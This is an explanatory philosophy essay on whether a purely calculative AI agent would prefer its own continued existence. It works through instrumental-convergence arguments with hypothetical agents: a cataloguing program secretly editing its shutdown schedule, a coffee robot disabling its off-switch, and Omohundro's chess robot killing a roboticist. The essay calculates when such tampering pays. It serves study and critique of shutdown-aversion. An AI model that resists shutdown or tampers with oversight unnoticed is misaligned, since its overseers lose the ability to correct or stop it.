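# Whether instrumental rationality alone leads an artificial agent to prefer its own continued existence

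## What is being asked, and in what terms?

For an artificial agent, self-preservation means acting to prevent or delay its own shutdown. Animals protect themselves out of fear, pain and an inherited urge to live. A computer program may have none of these, and philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether it would try to keep running anyway, simply because it can't do its job when it is off. Much of the debate goes back to Omohundro (2008), who claimed in *The Basic AI Drives* that a chess-playing robot would resist any attempt to turn it off unless its designers took special precautions.

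Suppose a program that feels nothing has the task of cataloguing a library's 1,000 photographs. It catalogues 100 an hour. At four in the afternoon, with 600 done, it comes across the server's maintenance schedule, which shows that the operators will switch the machine off at six. The program needs until eight to finish, and it has permission to edit the schedule.

Does the program prefer running until eight to being switched off at six? If so, is it rational for the program to act on that preference, say by moving the switch-off to nine? And will it actually do so? Writers easily slip from one of these questions to another. Omohundro's 2008 claim is a prediction about what the robot *will* do. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) gave advice instead: if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play once you are off, you *should* try to stay on. Because an agent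 can fail to do what it should, the prediction could be false even if the advice is sound.

### Goals, preferences and utilities

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. The cataloguing program's final goal is a complete catalogue. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent wants because it helps achieve a final goal. Free disk space is an instrumental goal for the program, which wants it only to store descriptions.

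*Instrumental rationality* is choosing the acts that best serve one's ends, given what one believes. Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of a person who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for them to stop buying cigarettes, and irrational to take no step towards quitting. An act can be instrumentally rational even if it rests on a false belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a woman wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin. Mixing the petrol with tonic would fit her ends and beliefs, even though it would be a terrible idea. Likewise, if the program believes that last month's maintenance schedule is current, it could edit the schedule with perfect instrumental rationality and gain nothing.

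A *preference* is a ranking of one outcome above another that guides choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) stresses that preferences are always comparative. An artificial agent might therefore rank being off below running, above it, or level with it. It might also not rank the two at all, because preferences can be incomplete.

A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes to represent an agent's preferences, with higher numbers for the outcomes the agent ranks higher. The word "utility" is misleading because economists once used it for quantities of pleasure, and explained preference as the pursuit of more pleasure. In the twentieth century they began to take preferences as basic and construct the numbers to match, so an outcome can now have high utility for an agent without the agent feeling anything.

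Most acts have more than one possible outcome, so the agent also needs a way to rate gambles. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the program gives a complete catalogue a utility of 1 and an incomplete one a utility of 0. If it leaves the schedule alone, there is a 20 per cent chance that it finishes by six anyway, because many of the remaining photographs may be duplicates. If it edits the schedule, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody notices and it finishes, and a 10 per cent chance that an operator notices and immediately turns the machine off, leaving the catalogue incomplete.

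$$EU(\text{leave}) = 0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.2$$

$$EU(\text{edit}) = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$$

On these numbers, editing is the rational act. The rule that an agent should pick the act with the highest expected utility is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), although it has rivals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, calls it a substantive assumption, but one about what instrumental rationality is, not what the agent wants. The rule is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes.

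### Ranking, rationality and behaviour

Suppose instead that the operators look at the schedule every few minutes, so that an edit escapes notice only one time in ten. Editing now has an expected utility of 0.1, while leaving the schedule alone still has 0.2. The program still prefers running until eight to stopping at six, because running until eight would complete the catalogue, but it is no longer rational for it to edit the schedule.

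Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, argues that something can be useful to an agent without being rational for it to pursue. Being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to get it, and he would probably fail. He is criticising Bostrom's statement of the *instrumental convergence thesis*, the best-known version of the claim that a wide range of final goals makes the same instrumental goals, including survival, worth pursuing. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, starts from the claim that certain things are useful to agents with many different goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow thinks the inference fails because it ignores costs, risks and alternatives. He also blames the phrase "will be incentivised", which can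 mean either that having something would be useful to an AI or that pursuing it would be rational, though the first is much easier to show.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's sentence at the same place but doubts the step for a different reason, which is that agents have more than one goal. Money would be useful to Thorstad, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. If the cataloguing program had a second final goal, to leave the operators' settings as it found them, it could prefer that the operators choose a stop at eight over a stop at six and still not change the schedule itself. It is less clear how far this applies to survival in general, because Thorstad is arguing about power on a scale that would be catastrophic for humanity, and staying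 switched on for two more hours is a much smaller offence than robbing a bank. The objection applies only where the agent's other goals count against the specific action it would have to take to survive.

An agent's actual behaviour may also differ from what would be rational for it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system that prefers to continue operating will resist shutdown only if it has an available action that affects the shutdown and a working policy that takes it. If the cataloguing program had no permission to edit the schedule, its ranking would have no effect. It is also not obvious that real AI systems have goals and optimise for them in the way the theory supposes, though Thorstad finds that many of the arguments assume this.

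The following terms describe an agent's behaviour without assuming its cause. An agent is *shutdown-averse* if it is disposed to prevent its shutdown, *shutdown-seeking* if it is disposed to bring it about, and *shutdown-neutral* if it is disposed to do neither. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, cites experiments in which present-day AI agents resisted deactivation in adversarial settings, and attributes this to the pursuit of goals by systems with tools and an awareness of their situation, not to a survival instinct. That may be right, but the behaviour alone doesn't establish it, since an agent that valued its own survival for its own sake could behave the same way.

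### Survival as an end and survival as a means

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from numerical feedback, offers a precise way to draw this distinction. At each step the agent receives a number, the *reward*, and its designers train or define it to maximise the sum of its rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to the same reward now.

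If the cataloguing program gets one point per photograph and γ is 0.99, the 400 photographs it could finish by eight are worth about 98.2 points at four o'clock, and the 200 it could finish by six are worth about 86.6. With γ at 0.9, both runs are worth almost exactly 10 points, differing by less than a hundred-millionth of a point. A program that discounts this steeply still ranks the longer run higher, but it would choose the shorter one if getting the longer one meant giving up even a tiny fraction of a point.

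Christopher Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, uses these ingredients to define two kinds of agent. One has continued existence as its final goal, and chooses its policy π (its rule for acting) to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{1}[\text{alive}_t]\right],$$

where the term in brackets after γ is 1 if the agent is still operating at step *t* and 0 if it is not. The other maximises

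$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step *t*. Survival appears nowhere in this second formula. It matters to the agent only so far as an agent that is off collects no reward.

Altman claims that watching a program's behaviour cannot reliably show whether it maximises reward or has survival as its final goal, and the formulas show why. While photographs remain, the cataloguing program earns one point for every step it operates and nothing once it is off, so the two sums grow together, term by term. They separate once the last photograph is in the catalogue. A program that maximises reward then gains nothing from further operation, while a program with survival as its final goal has as much reason as before to edit the schedule. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a similar point about a robot sent to fetch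 coffee, for which survival is useful only as long as the errand lasts. An observer can therefore learn something by waiting for the task to end, but many tasks people might give an AI system have no clear end.

If designers build an agent to value its own survival for its own sake, it will obviously prefer to survive. Bostrom observes that agents with human-like motivation often seem to place some final value on their own survival, but that artificial agents need not. The dispute is over whether an agent with some other final goal would also prefer to survive.

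### Shutdown and non-existence

*Shutdown* means any switching off of an agent, whether or not it can be switched on again. *Non-existence* is the permanent state in which the agent receives no more inputs and takes no more actions. Suppose a program is compiling a catalogue, and its operators turn the server off on Friday and restart it on Monday with the program's memory intact. The program has been shut down, but it has not entered non-existence. If its only goal is to complete the catalogue eventually, it loses nothing from the delay. If it discounts future rewards, it loses a little because the remaining rewards arrive later. If its deadline is Saturday, it loses everything it was working for. In all three cases, the program can evaluate the shutdown without considering its own non-existence.

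Even permanent shutdown need not affect whether an agent's goal is achieved. The task may already be complete, or another system may take it over, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* includes both among the cases in which continuing is of no use. The second is easy for software, since a program can copy itself exactly or move to another machine. Bostrom concludes that preserving one particular implementation need not be an important instrumental goal for such agents. If a duplicate of the cataloguing program will start work on another server at six, the original has little to gain by keeping itself running.

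A machine can also keep running but stop pursuing its original goal. Suppose the operators reprogram the machine overnight to sort invoices instead of cataloguing photographs. It will still be running in the morning, but the photographs will stay uncatalogued. Acting to keep one's present final goals from being changed is called *goal preservation*, and Bostrom regards it as in a sense more fundamental than survival for an agent reasoning about means.

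### What "purely calculative" leaves out

A *purely calculative agent* ranks outcomes and computes the best act, but has no affective states. An *affective state* is a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, such as fear, pain or joy. The cataloguing program wants a complete catalogue only in the sense that it ranks that outcome above the others and chooses accordingly. Bostrom worries about the word "drive" because it suggests a felt tug that willpower might sometimes resist. He notes that people file their tax returns to save themselves trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

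The description also leaves out any assessment of the agent's ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war, and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. If he intends to press it, his intentions, beliefs and desires fit together. On some theories of what people have reason to do, he still ought not to press it, because his end is worthless or worse. A purely calculative agent, as defined here, makes its intentions, beliefs and desires fit together but has no separate faculty for asking whether its ends deserve pursuit.

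This question presupposes that the agent has ends. Gallow asks why an intelligent system should need desires at all, when much existing technology performs its tasks without anything that deserves to be called a desire. He sets this doubt aside for the sake of argument, as most of the literature does.

If an agent has final goals, we can infer little about them from its competence. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He defines intelligence here as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a system could be excellent at all three and want only to count the grains of sand on an island.

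This claim is about which goals are possible, and it does not imply that they are all equally likely. Gallow notes that an agent trained for a task may well be more likely to want to perform it than to want something picked at random. But someone who knows only that an agent reasons well cannot assume that it wants what its designers wanted, or that it values its own survival. To predict anything about such an agent without knowing its goals, one has to ask what would be useful to it across a great many possible goals.

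## How does the argument from having a goal to wanting to survive run?

Almost any goal seems easier for an agent to achieve if the agent keeps running. Omohundro and Bostrom each based an argument on this idea, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the idea its best-known slogan, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The three differ in how much they claim.

### Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell

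In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on his 2008 paper, Omohundro (2009) broadly defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The definition applies whatever the goal is, and whether engineers build the system from neural networks or theorem provers. He then argues that such a system will come to maximise expected utility, because an agent that does anything else can lose resources for nothing. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, spending time and energy without ending up anywhere better by its own standards. An agent that can rewrite its own software has a reason to repair flaws like this, and Omohundro thinks the repairs eventually produce an expected-utility maximiser.

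Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, described a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games of chess as possible. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so it gives that future a very low utility and adopts the subgoal of preventing it. If it believes that a particular roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill that person, since its utility function doesn't penalize murder. Omohundro calls such subgoals "drives", which he defined in his 2008 paper as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so he allows for exceptions if a designer builds them in.

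The part about circular preferences supports the conclusion less than it may seem to, because removing a circle makes an agent's ranking consistent without making the agent prefer running to being off. An agent that ranked being off above everything else could be just as consistent. The chess robot prefers to run because it wants to win games, and it doesn't need perfect rationality to work out that it can't win any while it is off.

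Bostrom makes a more cautious argument. He argues that if an agent's final goal extends some way into the future, then in many scenarios the agent will be able to make the goal more likely to succeed if it is still around. This gives it an instrumental reason to try to be around. He concludes that even agents that place no final value on their survival would care about it instrumentally "to some degree", and "under a fairly wide range of conditions". These qualifications allow for other considerations that outweigh the reason, and for goals and situations in which there is no such reason. His claim here is weaker than his general thesis, which predicts what agents are likely to *pursue*.

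Russell gives the boldest version of the argument. Russell (2019) told an audience that a robot with an objective has an incentive to disable its own off-switch. In Scientific American, he called a machine's wish to preserve itself a "logical consequence" of the fact that it can't achieve its purpose if it is dead, rather than something innate or introduced by humans. Another set of his slides gives the argument in three lines: the robot must fetch the coffee, it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, and therefore it must disable its off-switch. Russell extends the point to "more or less *any* definite objective" in a passage that Conitzer (2026) quotes in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*.

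The three lines are incomplete as a logical argument. They imply that the robot must be on while it fetches the coffee, but it needs to disable the switch only if someone would otherwise press it and disabling it wouldn't spoil the errand. If nobody is near the switch and the café closes in three minutes, the robot should leave the switch alone and go.

### The missing steps

A complete version of the argument needs five premises.

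1. The agent has a goal about the future.
2. The goal is more likely to succeed if the agent keeps running.
3. The agent can foresee that someone may shut it down, and what this would mean for the goal.
4. The agent can do something to prevent the shutdown.
5. Preventing the shutdown costs the agent less than it gains.

It follows that the agent does better, by its own ranking, to prevent the shutdown than to let things take their course.

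Bostrom's paragraph on survival has only two premises, that the agent has a goal and that running helps it achieve that goal. These are enough to give the agent a reason to keep running. The Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, also requires foresight in its short entry on Russell's line. The agent must be aware enough of the big picture to see that the coffee won't arrive if it stops running. A present-day robot vacuum cleaner presumably doesn't connect being turned off with the floor staying dirty. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognising their instrumental reasons. If he is right, the need for foresight will become less of an obstacle as AI systems improve.

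The argument requires only that running improves the chance that the agent's goal is achieved. Any improvement gives the agent some reason to keep running, and the strength of that reason depends on the size of the improvement. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) presents the standard argument as resting on a stronger premise, that most goals are impossible to achieve once the agent has shut down. This is true of a robot whose goal is to fetch the coffee itself, but if its goal is for its owner to have a coffee, the owner can still go and buy one.

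### What the coffee robot should do

Suppose the robot's goal is for its owner to have a coffee, and it gives that outcome a utility of 10 and every other outcome 0. The owner has a 0.9 chance of getting the coffee if the robot is running and a 0.1 chance if it is off. There is a 0.3 chance that someone will switch the robot off before it sets out. The robot can prevent this by disabling the switch, which lowers its utility by *c*.

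$$EU(\text{leave the switch}) = 0.7 \times 0.9 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0.1 \times 10 = 6.6$$

$$EU(\text{disable it}) = 0.9 \times 10 - c = 9 - c$$

Before costs, then, disabling the switch gains the robot 2.4. It should do it at a cost of 1, and should not at a cost of 3. In general, where *q* is the chance of shutdown, *V* is the utility of success, and $p_{\text{on}}$ and $p_{\text{off}}$ are the chances of success with the agent on and off, preventing shutdown beats doing nothing when

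$$q\,(p_{\text{on}} - p_{\text{off}})\,V > c.$$

At either cost the robot prefers running, which is worth 9 to it, to being off, which is worth 1.

For a robot that cares only about coffee, the only cost is a lower chance of coffee. A cost of 1 would be a fall in the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.8, perhaps because the detour to the switch uses up time before the café closes. A cost of 3 would be a fall to 0.6. Breaking a vase on the way to the switch or frightening the owner would not count as a cost, so long as the owner still got the coffee. Gallow has a similar example in which an agent wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would be irrational for this agent to stop and develop advanced technology or hoard resources, since that would only delay the milk. Spending time on an off-switch can also delay it.

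A designer therefore can't make a single-minded robot more willing to accept shutdown by making its goal less important. If coffee is worth 5 instead of 10, the robot gains half as much from disabling the switch, but it also loses half as much, because all it can lose is chances of coffee. Lowering the value of coffee makes a difference only if the robot also wants something else.

The other figures matter a great deal. The table below varies them one at a time and keeps the agent's loss from tampering with the switch at 1.

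| What changes | Gain from tampering | Worth a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.4 | Yes |
| The chance of shutdown is only 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.8 | No |
| Tampering lowers the chance of shutdown only to 0.2 | 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.8 | No |
| Tampering attracts attention and raises the chance of shutdown to 0.5 | −0.2 × 0.8 × 10 = −1.6 | No |
| A stand-in robot would succeed 80 per cent of the time | 0.3 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.3 | No |
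| A stand-in robot would succeed 95 per cent of the time | 0.3 × (−0.05) × 10 = −0.15 | No |

With the better stand-in, the robot prefers being off to running, although its goal hasn't changed. Omohundro expects agents to protect themselves by making copies of themselves or other agents that share their goals, and he accepts that losing any one copy then matters less. But he thinks each copy will usually still want to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. This corresponds to the case where the robot expects to succeed 90 per cent of the time and its stand-in 80 per cent, which gives it a weak reason to keep running.

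Omohundro's chess robot has a much stronger reason to protect itself than the coffee robot, because it has much more left to do. If it expects to play 20 games a day for ten years, it has about 73,000 games ahead of it. Spending a day on its own protection means playing 20 fewer games, but if that day's work removes even a one-in-a-thousand chance of immediate, permanent shutdown, it saves 73 games on average. Omohundro predicts that his robot will harden its body, store its data in several places and defend itself against intruders. With so many games left to play, each of these precautions could easily save more games than it uses up. They would not be worthwhile for a robot on a ten-minute errand.

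All of these figures are based on the assumption that a press of the switch is bad luck, like a power cut. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a mathematical study of a robot that a human can switch off, shows that an agent that takes its reward function for granted has an incentive to disable the switch, except in the special case where the human is perfectly rational. If the robot were unsure what the human wanted, it could take the human reaching for the switch as evidence that it was about to do something unwelcome. It might then lower its estimate of how much good it would do by carrying on, which would reduce the gain from disabling the switch.

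The robot's interest in its switch depends on the numbers, so "drive" seems a misleading word for it. Hibbard (2015) argued in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that even "instrumental goal" is wrong, and that what others call drives or goals should be called actions. On that view, the robot has one goal, coffee, and disabling the switch is sometimes a step in its plan. The term "instrumental goal" is harmless as long as one remembers that the agent will drop such a goal once it stops helping.

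### Useful to have, rational to pursue

Gallow distinguishes between what would be valuable to have and what it is rational to pursue. For example, a robot may prefer to run even though it shouldn't accept a loss of 3 to make sure that it does. An argument about how an AI will behave needs a claim about what it is rational to pursue, since a claim about what is valuable can be true and tell us very little about behavior. Gallow remarks that if "power" means an ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, then power is valuable to everyone, but only in the sense that free birthday candles are, and nobody expects superintelligent machines to pursue those.

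Survival is a more plausible instrumental goal than having a candle, because continuing to run makes an agent much more likely to achieve a great many goals, while a candle does so for only a few. But a large benefit doesn't settle what to do, because the agent may have a better alternative.

Suppose the coffee robot can phone the café and arrange a delivery in case the robot doesn't turn up. The call lowers the robot's utility by 0.2. If the robot is switched off, the call raises the chance of coffee from 0.1 to 0.8.

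$$EU(\text{phone}) = 0.7 \times 9 + 0.3 \times 8 - 0.2 = 8.5$$

Disabling the switch has an expected utility of 8, after subtracting 1 for the act itself. This is better than doing nothing but worse than making the phone call. After the call, disabling the switch would gain the robot only 0.3, which is less than the 1 it would lose, so it should leave the switch alone. All five premises are true of this robot, yet it is not rational for it to prevent its shutdown. The argument needs a further premise, that no other available act is better than preventing shutdown.

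Gallow reports a reply that defenders of the argument have given in conversation, which is that the drawbacks that deter beings like us will be much smaller for a superintelligence, so it will be more willing to accept them. A very capable robot might disable its off switch remotely in a hundredth of a second, which would barely reduce its chance of getting coffee.

Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs will be low is assuming something about the agent's desires. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis doesn't justify that assumption, because it separates what an agent wants from how intelligent it is. If an agent strongly wanted not to interfere with switches, interfering would have a high cost for it, even if it could do so quickly.

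Both sides seem to be partly right. If we know that a robot wants only coffee, we know that all it can lose by disabling its switch is some chance of getting coffee. Skill reduces that loss, so the defenders' reply works for this robot. It doesn't work for the agent Gallow has in mind, whose desires we claim to know nothing about and which he studies by treating those desires as random. Skill also makes the alternatives quicker. A robot that can disable its switch in a hundredth of a second can probably order a delivery in about the same time, and whether it then also disables the switch depends on how far it trusts the café to deliver.

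### Agents with several goals

The robot considered so far has a single goal. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) applies his objection about agents with several goals to shutdown. He sets out the usual argument in three steps. For a wide range of goals and situations, agents would improve their chances of achieving their goals by preserving themselves. Agents with those goals are therefore likely to pursue self-preservation, which makes them likely to avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that even if we grant that AI systems maximise goals, a defender would have to show that self-preservation serves the agent's whole set of goals, which may include respect for human preferences, and specify how the agent balances those goals when they conflict. That requires assumptions about what the goals are and how much weight the agent gives each one.

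Disabling the switch gains the coffee robot 2.4 and loses it 1, a net gain of 1.4. If the robot also has a second final goal, to respect its owner's wish that it leave the switch alone, its choice depends on how much that goal counts. It leaves the switch alone if violating the wish counts for 2, but disables it if violating the wish counts for 1. If the robot is carrying medicine worth 100 on the same scale, disabling the switch gains it 24 and loses it 10, so a weight of 2 is far too small to stop it. An agent with some respect for its owner's wishes will therefore still disable the switch unless that respect outweighs the net gain from doing so, which grows with what is at stake in the task.

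Extra goals can also strengthen the case for survival. A robot that wants to fetch coffee in the morning and water the plants in the afternoon still has a reason to stay on after it has fetched the coffee. Thorstad's objection therefore works only if some of the agent's other goals count against staying on.

He does not show, or claim to show, that AI systems will have such goals and give them enough weight. He objects that the usual argument relies on the undefended assumption that they won't. He is also disputing a narrow claim, that it would be hard to shut down agents whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He points out that a catastrophe would itself set back many final goals, so the argument needs even stronger assumptions in that case than it does for a robot on an errand.

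Omohundro and Thorstad disagree less about the conditional claim than the tone of the debate suggests. Omohundro says that the effects of the drives will probably be quite negative unless designers include prosocial terms in the utility function, and a goal of respecting human preferences is one such term. Thorstad says that we can't predict whether an agent will resist shutdown until we know whether it has such goals. They differ over what to assume until we know. Omohundro treats an agent without those goals as the normal case, to which designers must make exceptions, while Thorstad asks for evidence that it is the normal case. Readers will side with Thorstad on this if they think ordinary training gives AI systems a good deal of concern for what people want, and with Omohundro if they think it mostly produces narrow pursuit of the task.

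### A conditional reason

Omohundro's advice that you should try to stay on if you want to play good chess is correctly framed as a conditional, and it doesn't assume that the agent fears anything. But "should" is too strong for the conditions he gives. If an agent has a goal about the future, and the goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent keeps running, then the agent has *a reason* to keep running, which is what Bostrom concludes. For it to be rational to act on that reason, the agent must also be able to foresee and prevent its shutdown, preventing it must help the agent's goals overall more than it harms them, and the agent must have no better option.

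The argument doesn't establish how often these conditions hold. Omohundro mentions a goal for which they fail, turning oneself off, and dismisses it as perverse and irrelevant to most real systems. He may well be right, but that is a claim about which goals real systems will have, and the argument from goals to survival can't establish it.

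## Can an agent without feelings rank its own non-existence?

The coffee robot valued running at 9 and being off at 1. To assign those values, an agent must be able to compare futures with and without itself on a single scale. People do this partly by feeling, since most dread death. A purely calculative agent doesn't feel dread, so it needs some other basis for the value it gives to being off.

Many economists treat a preference as only a disposition to choose. On that view, a program that reliably picks the option that keeps it running prefers to keep running, whatever goes on inside it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that one option is more desirable or choice-worthy than another, which explains the choice. It is less clear that a machine can make such judgements, but they don't require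 feelings either. A person can calmly judge one insurance policy better than another, even if both pay out only after their death.

### Four axioms and a theorem

Suppose the cataloguing program has described 600 of its 1,000 photographs and faces three possible outcomes. It could finish the catalogue. The operators could switch it off permanently, leaving 600 descriptions. Or a disk fault could destroy the catalogue and the photographs, leaving the program running with nothing to do. It ranks the outcomes in that order, so it would rather stop existing with 600 descriptions saved than keep running with none.

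A ranking like this doesn't tell the program which risks to take. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out four conditions, or axioms, for preferences over lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. For the cataloguing program, the axioms come to this:

1. *Completeness.* Given any two options, the program prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
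2. *Transitivity.* If it ranks finishing at least as high as being off, and being off at least as high as losing the catalogue, then it ranks finishing at least as high as losing the catalogue.
3. *Continuity.* Since being off comes between finishing and losing the catalogue, there is some lottery between those two that the program ranks level with being off.
4. *Independence.* If it prefers being off to losing the catalogue, it also prefers a lottery with some chance of being off to an otherwise identical lottery with the same chance of losing the catalogue.

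Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The agent need not do any arithmetic for this to be true.

Nothing in the axioms concerns the agent's survival or whether the agent is present in an outcome. "The program is off for good and 600 descriptions exist" is an outcome, just as "the disk fails" is.

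### Putting a number on being off

The usual way to find a utility is to offer the agent a standard gamble. Give finishing the catalogue a utility of 1 and losing it a utility of 0. Then let the program choose between being off for certain and a lottery in which it either finishes the catalogue or loses it. If the chance of finishing is 90 per cent, the program takes the lottery. If the chance is 5 per cent, it chooses to be off. Suppose it is indifferent at 30 per cent. Being off must then have the same utility as that lottery:

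$$u(\text{off}) = 0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0 = 0.3$$

The 0.3 has meaning only in relation to the utilities of the other two outcomes. If losing the catalogue has a utility of 1 and finishing it has a utility of 5, being off has a utility of 2.2, which is still three tenths of the way up. On a scale from −3 to 7, its utility is exactly 0. So it makes no sense to ask whether non-existence has zero or negative utility for an agent in any absolute sense. A frightened person and an unfeeling program could both assign 0.3 to their own end, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, utilities of this kind have no absolute level, and we can't compare them between agents without further assumptions.

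Suppose another program is indifferent between finishing the catalogue and being off, perhaps because its designers made it value a free server just as highly. Its utility for being off is 1, so it will choose being off over any lottery with some chance of losing the catalogue. Both programs satisfy the axioms. Whatever number we assign as the utility of being off, a program that ranks lotteries by expected utility will satisfy all four axioms, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem holds in both directions.

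Supporters of the axioms accept that consistency doesn't determine a ranking. Yudkowsky (2019) argues in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that agents with inconsistent preferences defeat their own purposes, but he notes that there are at least six consistent ways to rank pizza toppings and no logical basis for choosing between them. Likewise, there are six strict rankings of being off now, being off tonight and never being off, and being off now comes first in two of them.

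Gallow proves something similar about acts. If two acts available in a single decision have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires make the first more rational than the second, and infinitely many do the reverse. This holds for disabling an off-switch and leaving it alone, provided their expected consequences differ. Gallow adds that this is no objection to the instrumental convergence thesis, which is about what agents are *likely* to pursue.

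### Being off in different worlds

So far "off" has meant one specific outcome, in which 600 descriptions are saved and nobody writes the rest. But the program could be off in many different circumstances, and it may rank some of them much higher than others.

In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, an agent can rank its own non-existence because its preferences are about propositions, which can be treated as sets of possible worlds. "The program is off for good after six" is the set of all worlds in which that is true. Its desirability is the average desirability of the different ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is given that the proposition is true.

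Suppose that if the program is off, there is a 50% chance that a duplicate will finish the job. The program's only goal is a complete catalogue, so it assigns a value of 1 to worlds where the duplicate finishes it. It still assigns 0.3 to worlds with no duplicate.

$$Des(\text{off}) = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.65$$

If continuing to run would give the program a 60 per cent chance of finishing the catalogue and a 40 per cent chance of losing all of it, the program should prefer to be off. To reach this conclusion, it only has to estimate what would happen to the catalogue, not imagine what being off is like.

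### What the axioms exclude

Although the axioms allow any ranking of non-existence, they limit how an agent can act on its ranking. For example, independence rules out changing a preference between two options because of a risk that is the same for both. Suppose the program prefers being off with 600 descriptions saved to a gamble on finishing. If it then learns that a flood has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the server tonight whatever the program chooses, it should still prefer being off to the gamble.

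Continuity has a more striking consequence: an agent can't treat its own end as infinitely bad. Suppose the program can stop at 999 photographs, with a utility of 0.999, or try for the last one at some risk *r* of permanent shutdown. If the shutdown comes, the operators will restore the four o'clock backup, so the program will be off with 600 descriptions, which has a utility of 0.3. It should go on if

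$$(1 - r) \times 1 + r \times 0.3 > 0.999,$$

which is true for any risk below 1 in 700. If it put that outcome at minus one million instead, it should still accept a risk of just under one in a billion for the sake of a single photograph. Only a utility of minus infinity would make every risk too great, and the theorem doesn't allow infinite utilities.

Many people find this unacceptable when the death would be their own, and say they wouldn't take any chance of death to gain $10. The usual reply is that they would cross a road to pick up a $10 note, which carries a small chance of being killed by a car. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, agree that people take such risks, but point out that this doesn't show it would be unreasonable to refuse. They also see a drawback to refusing every time, since many small gains can add up to a very large one.

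An agent that refuses is at least harder to exploit than one with circular preferences. Bales (2023) reports in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss to an agent merely because it violates continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to remove a 10 per cent risk of disaster, and the same penny to remove a risk of 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent or any smaller amount. The agent gets something it wants each time, although the pattern looks odd. Bales thinks an advanced AI could well violate continuity. For instance, an AI that treated suffering as bad in proportion to the number of people affected would treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

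Some philosophers have defended decision theories that drop continuity and give avoiding catastrophe absolute priority over lesser goods. An agent could take the same attitude to its own shutdown. A program built to catalogue photographs that gave survival this priority would compare options by their chance of keeping it running, and would consider the photographs only when those chances were equal. It would probably catalogue very little, because there would nearly always be one more precaution to take. The continuity axiom of expected utility theory rules out such an unlimited aversion to non-existence, but it is one of the easier axioms to doubt.

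### How economists handle death

Economists often need to model people's choices about deadly risks, such as how much to spend on a safer car. The standard method is to use *state-dependent utilities*, which means giving a person one utility function for wealth if they live and another if they die. For someone with wealth *w* and a chance *p* of dying this year,

$$EU = (1-p)\,u_{\text{alive}}(w) + p\,u_{\text{dead}}(w).$$

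The second function represents how the living person ranks the prospect of dying and leaving that much money behind, not how well off the dead person is. A parent might care a lot about the amount, while someone with no heirs or favourite causes might not care.

Economists usually assume that people prefer being alive at any given level of wealth, and that an extra pound is worth more to them alive than dead. These assumptions are about people and don't follow from the axioms. With them, the model gives a finite price for safety. If someone would pay at most £50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they are trading money for safety at £5 million per death avoided.

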